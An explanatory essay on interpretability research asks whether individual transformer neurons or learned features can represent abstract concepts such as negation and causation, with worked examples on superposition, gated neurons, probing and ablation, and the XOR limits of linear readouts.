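# Whether individual neurons or learned features can represent abstract concepts such as negation and causality

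## Neurons, features and what it takes to represent a concept

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Because the rules aren't written by hand, nobody knows in advance what the numbers inside stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and they have often found single units that respond to a concrete thing, such as a bridge, a language or a person's name. It is much less clear whether a unit can also stand for something abstract, like "not" or "causes". Some researchers look for such concepts in the network's own neurons, some in features that a second model learns from the network's activity, and some in operations that many units carry out together. Judging between these approaches requires knowing something about what a neuron does and deciding what "represents"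 should mean.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any point, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for each token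 in its vocabulary and assigns a higher probability to tokens whose vectors match it better.

The layers alternate between two kinds. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons and process each token's vector separately. So in "the door is not locked", a neuron processing "locked" can respond to the "not" only if an earlier attention layer has moved information about "not" into the vector for "locked".

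An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream, so the neurons can't each have their own dimension.

A neuron has an input vector u and an output vector w, both fixed after training. It takes the dot product of u with the residual stream x by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The dot product is large when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. An activation function then turns this number into the neuron's activation. In older designs, that is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, or a similar function. The neuron then adds its activation times w to the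 stream. With ReLU, the stream gains 3w if u · x is 3 and nothing if u · x is −3. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines how much of the fixed vector w is added.

### Gated neurons, and what a minus sign means

Many recent models, including the Llama and OLMo families, use a slightly more complicated neuron, the SwiGLU neuron. It has a second vector on the input side, the gate vector g, and it adds this to the stream:

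Swish(g · x) × (u · x) × w

Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^−z). For large positive z it is almost equal to z, and for large negative z it is almost zero. In between it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

When g · x is 3, Swish gives 2.86 and the gate is open. If u · x is then 2, the activation is 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7w. If u · x is −2, the activation is −5.7 and the neuron subtracts 5.7w. When g · x is −1, Swish gives −0.27, so if u · x is −2, the two minus signs cancel and the neuron adds 0.54w. This effect is weak but grows with the size of u · x. A gated neuron therefore has four combinations of signs, while an older neuron without a gate is only on or off.

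Different sign combinations of a neuron's gate and its other input can occur in quite different contexts. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examine a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector nearly matches the stored vector for the token "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the other input negative, so the neuron suppressed "again". The strongest of these cases mostly came just before another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In another 17% both were negative, and the strongest activations came where "again" was a good continuation, for instance after "once". The researchers found no pattern in the other two combinations. A tool that collects only the largest positive activations overall would have missed the suppression of "again", which is this neuron's clearest behavior.

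*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron promotes the token "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. When the gate is open, the neuron does so only through negative activations. For reasons like these, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles".

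The signs of a neuron's weights and activations are unrelated to the word "not". Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of both u and w leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of an activation can be interpreted only when the direction of w is known. They also describe neurons that could detect "minus *review*", meaning that the model currently predicts that the next word will not be "review". This concerns the model's prediction, whereas a unit for negation would have to track what the sentence denies.

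### Directions, and more concepts than dimensions

A direction is the way a fixed vector points in the space of activations. Moving along it is supposed to mean more or less of some property. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes two ideas that people conflate. The first is that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The second is that each concept takes up a single dimension. Olah thinks the first matters much more. The days of the week, for example, might form a continuous loop, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, and still add to other concepts in the ordinary way.

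A neuron is also a direction in its layer's activation space, the one along which only that neuron's activation changes. This direction is arguably special because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such natural axes. If one rotated the whole stream and every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. A learned feature can be any direction, and researchers need a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to find it.

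Researchers look beyond individual neurons mostly because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when the training data make it useful.

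For example, three concepts can be represented in two dimensions by vectors 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). An input is stored as the sum of the vectors for the concepts present in it. A concept is read back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's own vector, then applying ReLU. Each concept vector's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5, which is the interference.

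| Concepts present | Stored vector | Raw readings of A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A occurs alone, the interference is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the reading is perfect. If two concepts occur together, each reads at half strength, and if all three do, they cancel out and read as zero.

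Whether the overlapping scheme is better therefore depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose each one occurs in 1 input out of 100, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, and the scheme's average squared error over the three readings is about 0.00015. Giving A and B an axis each and always guessing C's average value produces an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as large. But if each concept occurs in half of all inputs, the overlapping scheme has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.25 for dropping C. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained with five concepts and two dimensions. On dense data, the network represented the two most important concepts at right angles and ignored the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

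Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The interference between any two of them can be far smaller than a half.

If the two coordinates in the example are the activations of two neurons, the first neuron is at 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The second is at 0 for A, positive for B and negative for C. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though each concept has a single direction of its own.

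Negation isn't rare in ordinary text, and it always occurs with something to negate, so a storage scheme that suits rare concepts occurring alone may suit it badly. This is only a guess, because the arithmetic comes from a toy model.

Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common concepts that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token correctly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two concepts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the mixed neuron, even though no directions overlap. Cammarata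 argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the image model that made the idea popular. Superposition is thus one disputed explanation for polysemanticity, which is itself an observation about what makes neurons fire.

Whether a neuron looks mixed depends on what counts as one concept. The "John" neuron looks mixed when judged by its inputs (hacking software, the New Testament), but seems to represent a single concept when judged by its output.

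### Tools for testing a unit

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train on a model's activations, each labelled by, for example, whether the input sentence was affirmative or negated. If the probe classifies new sentences accurately, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form. Probing does not alter the model's computation.

The other tools interfere with the model. In an ablation, the researcher removes a unit or a direction, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and looks at what changes in the output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each run, and prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most activations therefore hardly matter on any given token, so an explanation of a neuron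 based on its weak activations may explain very little.

In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the residual stream, or subtracts it, and checks whether the output shifts as it should if the direction has its supposed meaning.

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The door is locked" and "The door is not locked". The researcher runs the model on both, copies the activation of one unit from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the model now answers as though the door were unlocked, that unit carried information about the negation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention and note that it only sets a unit to values the network reaches on actual inputs. Steering has no such limit, and a large enough change to the activations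 can put the model into a state that no text would produce, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### Three standards for "represents"

When researchers say that a unit represents a concept, they may mean that the concept can be read from the unit's activity, that the unit responds selectively to the concept, or that the model uses the unit in the way the concept requires. Researchers often report evidence for one of these claims as if it established the others.

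Readability, the weakest requirement, means that someone who sees the unit's activation can tell whether the concept is present. A successful probe shows this. But in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The activations of such a network still carry information about its input, and a classifier can often extract it. A probing result is therefore much more informative when compared with the same probe's score on an untrained network.

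A selective unit responds to the concept and to little else. Two rates describe this: specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the unit fires, and sensitivity, which is how often the unit fires when the concept is present. Both terms are Anthropic's. Researchers usually check specificity, since they only have to read texts on which the unit fired. Sensitivity is harder to check because someone has to find the concept in a large body of text without relying on the unit's activations, and a concept like causation has no agreed list of words to search for.

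Use is the most demanding requirement. The model's later computation has to depend on the unit, and changing the unit has to change the output in the way the concept predicts. Geiger and colleagues draw on a philosophical tradition in which an internal state has content only if it has the right causes and the right effects. Bricken and colleagues similarly require that what a feature does agree with what activates it. If ablating a unit makes a model worse at negated questions, that is weak evidence that the unit represents negation, because damage to almost any important part could do the same. Removing a negation unit should make the model treat "the door is not locked" as "the door is locked", and activating it on an affirmative sentence should flip the answer.

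A hypothetical neuron fires whenever a sentence contains the word "not". A researcher tests it on 1,000 sentences, 200 of which are negated. Of the negated sentences, 120 contain "not" and the other 80 use "never", "nobody" or "without". Another 30 sentences contain "not only", as in "she not only sings but dances", which denies nothing. The neuron therefore fires on 150 sentences, 80% of which are negated, and it fires on 60% of all the negated sentences. A classifier that uses only this neuron labels 890 of the 1,000 sentences correctly. It would score 100% on a narrower test set where every negated sentence contains "not" and no sentence contains "not only". Negation can thus be read from the neuron on some datasets even though the neuron responds to a word rather than to the concept.

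Suppose next that the researcher ablates the neuron and none of the model's answers change. Perhaps the later layers get the sentence's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated) from somewhere else, in which case the concept can be read from this neuron but the model doesn't use the neuron's output. Or a second neuron could do the same job and compensate for the loss, so a null result from ablating one neuron doesn't quite prove that the model ignores it. Ablating both would help distinguish these explanations.

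A model can also use a neuron for negation even though the neuron isn't selective for it. Suppose that a neuron fires on negated clauses, Korean text and HTTP requests, and that removing it makes the model treat every negated sentence as affirmative. The model uses this neuron for negation, but as a negation detector it would give false positives on Korean text and HTTP requests.

### Two senses of "causal"

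Interpretability papers call evidence "causal" when it comes from an intervention, in which researchers change an activation and observe the output. Such evidence can be about any concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Causation is also a concept that a model might represent, and it distinguishes "the frost killed the crops" from "the frost came before the harvest". A probe that separates those two sentences gives evidence about the concept of causation, but that evidence isn't causal because the probe doesn't change any activations. Calling the experiment an intervention and reserving "causation" and "causality" for the concept avoids this confusion. To show that a unit represents causation in the full sense, researchers would need to intervene on the unit and find that the model's output about what causes what changes.

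## Why negation and causation are harder to represent than objects

"Dog" stands for a property that an input either has or lacks, so a unit that is active exactly when a text mentions a dog captures most of what matters about the concept. "Not" is an operator that turns one statement, such as "the door is locked", into a different one. "Causes" is a relation between two things, and swapping them changes the claim. A unit that is active whenever a text contains a denial or a causal claim therefore leaves out most of the information, namely what the text denies or which thing caused which.

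Negation is simpler in logic than in ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes logical negation as a connective that switches a statement between true and false and can apply to its own output, so "It is not the case that the door is not locked" means "the door is locked". In ordinary language, "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or only that somebody stayed, depending on how much of the sentence the "not" covers. Denying something also differs from asserting its opposite. A wall that is not white could be grey rather than black.

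### Why adding a "not" vector isn't enough

Many facts fit the idea that concepts combine by addition. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking which country the Colosseum is in, where "Colosseum" and "country" each independently push the model towards "Italy". The paper contrasts this with "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "not" alone gives no hint about which animal to name because it can go with any concept.

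Suppose that a network stored "not Y" as the vector for Y plus a vector n that is the same for every Y. Let r be the stored vector for the token "solid" minus the one for "gas", so that the model prefers "solid" when the dot product of r with the stream is positive. Then

r · (Y + n) = r · Y + r · n

The last term doesn't contain Y, so "not" shifts the preference by a fixed amount, s, whatever it negates. If r · Y is 4 for "solid" and −4 for "gas", a prompt asking for a state of matter gives these results:

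| Phrase | Preference for "solid" over "gas" | What negation requires |
|---|---|---|
| not gas | −4 + s | above 0 |
| not solid | 4 + s | below 0 |

The first row requires s > 4, and the second requires s < −4. With s = 5, the model correctly prefers "solid" by 1 after "not gas". But it also prefers "solid" by 9 after "not solid", a stronger preference than without the "not".

Multiplying by −1 would work better than adding a vector. It reverses both preferences, and doing it twice restores the original, whereas adding n twice gives Y + 2n. *Vector logic allows counterfactual virtualization by The Square Root of NOT* (2020) similarly represents logical negation as a matrix that acts on truth values, which are vectors. If "true" is (1, 0) and "false" is (0, 1), the matrix swaps the two coordinates.

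Applying a fixed matrix is a linear operation, but a language model has to apply it only to negated sentences. The model's response to a sentence's content therefore depends on whether another part of the input negates it, and no fixed linear readout allows this.

### The exclusive-or pattern

Negation's effect on truth gives a cleaner version of the argument. Every simple factual sentence either affirms or denies a core claim. Let c be 1 if the core claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let d be 1 if the sentence denies the claim and 0 if it affirms it.

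| Sentence | c | d | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | no |
| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 0 | no |
| Paris is not in Spain | 0 | 1 | yes |

The sentence is true when exactly one of c and d is 1, a pattern logicians call exclusive or (XOR). It is then either affirmative with a true core claim or negated with a false one.

A linear classifier computes a score, ac + bd + k, and labels the sentence true if the score is positive. The weights a and b and the constant k are the same for all sentences. To get all four right, it needs:

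- a + k > 0 for "Paris is in France"
- b + k > 0 for "Paris is not in Spain"
- k < 0 for "Paris is in Spain"
- a + b + k < 0 for "Paris is not in France"

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + 2k > 0. Adding the last two gives a + b + 2k < 0. These contradict each other, so no linear function of c and d can satisfy all four conditions. A linear function can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, c + d − 0.5 is wrong only for "Paris is not in France".

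However, a single nonlinear step is enough. The outputs of two ReLU neurons, ReLU(c − d) and ReLU(d − c), add up to 1 when c and d differ and to 0 when they are equal. The gated neurons of recent models can do this more directly because they multiply two inputs. If C is +1 for a true core claim and −1 for a false one, and P is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, then the sentence is true when C × P is +1.

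A gated neuron that receives P at its gate and C at its other input has the activation Swish(P) × C. When the core claim is true, the activation is 0.73 in an affirmative sentence and −0.27 in a negated one. When the core claim is false, the signs are reversed. The sign is right in all four cases, but the response to negated sentences is weaker. Adding a second neuron with the same output vector and both input vectors reversed corrects this imbalance, because the two activations add up to exactly C × P.

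So the computation takes little compute, but it depends on earlier layers representing the truth of the core claim along one direction, whatever the claim is about. If the truth of "Paris is in France" and the truth of "gold is a metal" were on unrelated directions, each would need its own neurons. Coding truth as plus or minus one is also a simplification. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on average across 16 models, the directions that probes find for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites.

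Negating a concept is harder than negating a truth value because the result depends on the concept. "Not gas" has to indicate solids and liquids, and "not in Asia" has to indicate the other continents. One neuron can only add multiples of its single output vector, so it can't produce all of these results by itself. It could supply a signal that other units combine with the concept being negated.

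### What the argument leaves open

A model could still have a direction for "not". A linear readout can't compute the truth of the sentence from c and d, but a "not" direction could supply d to a later nonlinear step. Zhou and colleagues found that by the fourth layer, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at Y whether a "not" applied to it. They add that simple addition still can't explain how the model understands the phrase.

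Such a direction can also be used for steering. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) computes one from pairs of sentences that differ only in polarity, and the researchers add it during generation to introduce negation or subtract it to remove it. This is compatible with the argument because a vector added in a middle layer still passes through the nonlinear steps above it. Even with a purely linear readout, a fixed shift could make the word "not" more likely. Steering that makes a model write "not" is therefore weaker evidence than steering that reverses its answer to a question.

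Once some layer has combined c and d, the result can have a direction of its own, which a linear probe can read. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximate a model's activation at the end of a statement as

topic average + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and t_G and t_P are two directions. Since τ is the truth value of the whole sentence, including any "not", multiplying it by p undoes the negation and gives the truth value of the core claim, τp. In this model, the activation contains the truth value both before and after negation.

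An affirmative sentence is true exactly when its core claim (the sentence without any negation) is true, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish the truth of the sentence from the truth of the claim. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a truth axis to affirmative statements in a small model. The axis ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98.1% of the time for affirmative statements but only 7.9% of the time for negated ones, because it mostly tracked the truth of the core claim, which is false when the negated statement is true.

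Even when a probe reads the exclusive-or correctly, the exclusive-or may be a by-product of how the network encodes the two features. In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter suggests that a network may encode one feature slightly differently when another is present, and that this alone could make their exclusive-or readable. Another points out that a network would have good reason to compute the exclusive-or when one of the features is "not". Distinguishing these explanations requires intervening on the network.

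### The direction and sign of causation

Causation between particular events runs in only one direction, unlike a symmetric relation such as marriage. If "the drought caused the famine" (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, 2022) is true, then the famine didn't cause the drought. Claims about kinds of events can hold in both directions, since debt can cause stress and stress can cause debt. For such pairs, a reader has to get the direction from the sentence, because knowing what debt and stress are isn't enough to tell which one is meant as the cause.

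Adding concept vectors together loses the information about which event caused which. If "drought" is (1, 0, 0), "famine" is (0, 1, 0) and "this is a causal claim" is (0, 0, 1), then "the drought caused the famine" and "the famine caused the drought" both add up to (1, 1, 1), and a unit that reads the third coordinate gives 1 for both. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the same point about a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. The network also needs to record roles, for instance by transforming the vectors for cause and effect differently before adding them. Giving each pairing of a word and a role its own unrelated vector would also preserve the distinction, but Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that language would need impractically many of these vectors.

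Word order might look like a substitute for roles, because English often names the cause first. But some verbs put the effect first:

| Sentence | Is the drought named first? | Does the verb put the cause first? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drought caused the famine | yes | yes | drought |
| The famine caused the drought | no | yes | famine |
| The drought resulted from the famine | yes | no | famine |
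| The famine resulted from the drought | no | no | drought |

The drought is the cause when the answers in the two middle columns match. Swapping "yes" and "no" in one of those columns gives the exclusive-or pattern, so the proof for negation applies here too, and no linear function of word order and verb type identifies the cause in all four sentences.

The direction of a causal relation is separate from its sign, which is whether the cause brings about the effect or prevents it. "The dam caused the flood" and "the dam prevented the flood" have the same direction but opposite signs. If +1 stands for causing, −1 for preventing and 0 for having no effect, "the dam did not cause the flood" rules out +1 but not 0 or −1. A unit that responds the same way to "did not cause" and "prevented" therefore doesn't distinguish denying that something was a cause from claiming that it was preventive.

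Correlation is symmetric, so storms correlate with low barometer readings exactly as strongly as low readings correlate with storms. Time order has a direction, but an earlier event doesn't necessarily cause a later one. A barometer falls before a storm because falling air pressure causes both. Suppose the reading is low on 100 days out of 200, and storms follow on 80 of those days and on 10 of the others. If someone then forces the needle down on 100 days chosen at random, storms should follow on about 45 of them, which matches the overall rate. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, describes this way of finding causes as varying individual circumstances and observing whether the phenomenon changes.

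A model can represent a causal claim without treating it as true. To understand "the barometer caused the storm", it has to assign the barometer the role of cause, even if it then rejects the claim. Experiments on how a model parses causal sentences therefore don't test whether it can work out what causes what.

### A ladder for the evidence

These distinctions give four steps on which to place a unit, from a response to a word up to the operator or relation itself.

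| Step | Negation | Causation | Evidence that a unit reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector of a word | Responds to "not" | Responds to "causes" | Activity follows the word, even in phrases like "not only" |
| 2. Marker of a context | Responds to passages involving negation | Responds to passages involving causes | Activity persists with other wordings, such as "failed to" or "led to" |
| 3. Polarity or causal direction of a proposition | Distinguishes what the sentence denies from what it affirms | Distinguishes cause from effect | Activity changes when "not" moves to another clause, or when cause and effect trade places |
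| 4. The operator or relation itself | Helps to negate any content | Helps to relate any two contents in the right roles | Changing the unit changes answers correctly for contents that played no part in finding it |

A neuron described in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) shows why the second step is easy to overrate. Its gate detects contexts involving negation or polarity, but the neuron seems to respond to negative and positive as a topic and shows no sign of tracking what a sentence denies. Its strongest positive activations come from code with comparison and negation operators and from a text explaining that x − y equals x + (−y). A sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817" contains a real negation but drives the neuron strongly negative, apparently because of the word "until".

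At the third step, a unit has to represent the polarity of each proposition separately. In "the door is locked but the window is not", one number for the whole sentence can't show whether each clause is negated, although a unit could have a different activation at each clause. The fourth step also involves the weights that combine polarity with content, so a unit can be only part of the operator.

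Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, describe a case between the third and fourth steps. They looked for a group of directions that records whether two statements about the same event have the same polarity. The group they found using "did not" also worked for "failed to", but it did not transfer reliably between pairs of statements about the same event and pairs about different events.

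## The case for single neurons

If a language model can have a neuron for Colorado, it might also have one for "not". This would be convenient, because researchers can study neurons without training a second model to find them. Researchers were fairly optimistic about neurons until about 2020, mostly gave up on them over the next few years, and returned to them in 2026. Nearly all of the debate has been about whether neurons have clear meanings at all, but a network could have neurons with clear meanings and still have none for negation.

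### How neurons fell out of favour

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed this unit at a high or low value, the network wrote reviews with the matching tone. The "sentiment neuron" belonged to an older type of network without MLP layers, but it was still a promising example of a neuron representing an abstract concept, since no single word makes a review positive. It is weaker evidence about negation, because a unit that only adds up pleasant and unpleasant words will classify most reviews correctly even if it gets "not good" wrong.

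In 2021, OpenAI researchers described "multimodal neurons" in an image model called CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These look very different, so the neuron was responding to their shared subject rather than a visual pattern.

By then, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 had become more famous, though it was less tidy because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a car feature in the same network that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing information about cars in the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Superposition became the leading explanation for these findings.

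The case for single neurons looked even weaker in language models. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain each neuron of a much smaller model, based on passages that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the project scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

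Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset, so even a good explanation might not hold for other text. A neuron's strongest activations may suggest one concept in an encyclopedia and another in a collection of novels. Shone and Dunlap list this dependence on the dataset among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

Some researchers kept studying small groups of neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes limited to k neurons and varied k. With k = 1, the probe tests whether a feature can be read from a single neuron. But the pessimistic view remained standard. As late as March 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* described individual neurons in language models as very rarely interpretable in a straightforward way.

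### How many neurons a behaviour needs

One way to make the case for neurons is to show that a few of them account for a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and "The secretary near the cars" with "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 sentence pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the two verb forms' scores. They kept the neurons that contributed most, replaced the activations of all the others with averages, and tested the altered model on 40 new pairs.

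They used two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when only the selected neurons keep their real activations. Completeness is the share that remains when only the selected neurons lose theirs, so lower is better. Suppose the full model scores "have" 5 points above "has", and the gap is 1 point when every neuron's activation is replaced by its average. If the selected neurons alone produce a gap of 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. If the gap is 1.2 without them, completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05.

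About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect values on both measures, and about as many SAE features were needed for the same job. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because researchers had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which are sums over all the layer's neurons, rather than the neurons' own activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating contributions removed the remaining difference between neurons and SAE features.

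This shows that neurons are a compact way to divide up the computation, but not that each of the 200 means something. Arora and colleagues studied meaning in a second experiment, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they make up only 9% of the important ones.

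The most striking result is for a single neuron in layer 23, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". In a set of 50 questions, changing this neuron's activation alone flipped most answers from the capital to the state. It seems to me that the neuron promotes capitals as a kind of answer, while other neurons supply the information that Texas goes with Austin. Because the neuron works for many different states, one could also say that it represents the relation "is the capital of", but that is a stronger claim and seems to fit the evidence less well.

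### The rereading of the old examples

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued as a working hypothesis that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata first reconsiders the car feature among the dog neurons. If the network had been storing cars there, later neurons would have to read the combination back out, and none do. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that resembles such storage.

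The last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret because of ordinary problems with its architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and with weak tools, which made those layers look less interpretable than they were. When Cammarata trained the network with now-common architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Under the superposition hypothesis, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things together. But when Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had coarser neurons instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

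The evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) mainly do one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related things, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated because the tool used only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

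Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that, and so on. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

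This process could help or hinder a neuron in representing an abstract concept. A neuron might expand from "not" to "never" to "failed to", and come close to representing negation. It might equally expand from "not" to "not only" to "but also", because these words occur together. An auditor could reasonably describe either neuron as having one main function with related offshoots. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show whether neurons group words by meaning or by how often they occur together.

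### Descriptions that predict activations

A clear description should let someone predict what a neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in which removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description had to explain these activations.

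They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" based on these connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on the neurons, and the descriptions passed three kinds of test:

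- A model that saw only the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model could use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

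The last result is impressive, because a vague description would give a writer little guidance. The first is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the model judges passages correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires in them. Among 100,000 passages, the model will correctly pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but it will also pick out 4,995 in which it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions will be right.

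Comparison with random text is also a weak test of whether a neuron represents an abstract concept. The description "fires on negation" would score well against random passages even if the neuron responded only to the word "not". Telling these apart would require passages with words like "never", which negates without using "not", and phrases like "not only", which contains "not" but doesn't negate what follows.

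### What a neuron writes

The 2023 explanations described a neuron by its input, the text that makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap described neurons by their output, the words they make more likely. The automatic description of when the "John" neuron fires doesn't mention John, although the neuron makes "John" more likely in both of its contexts.

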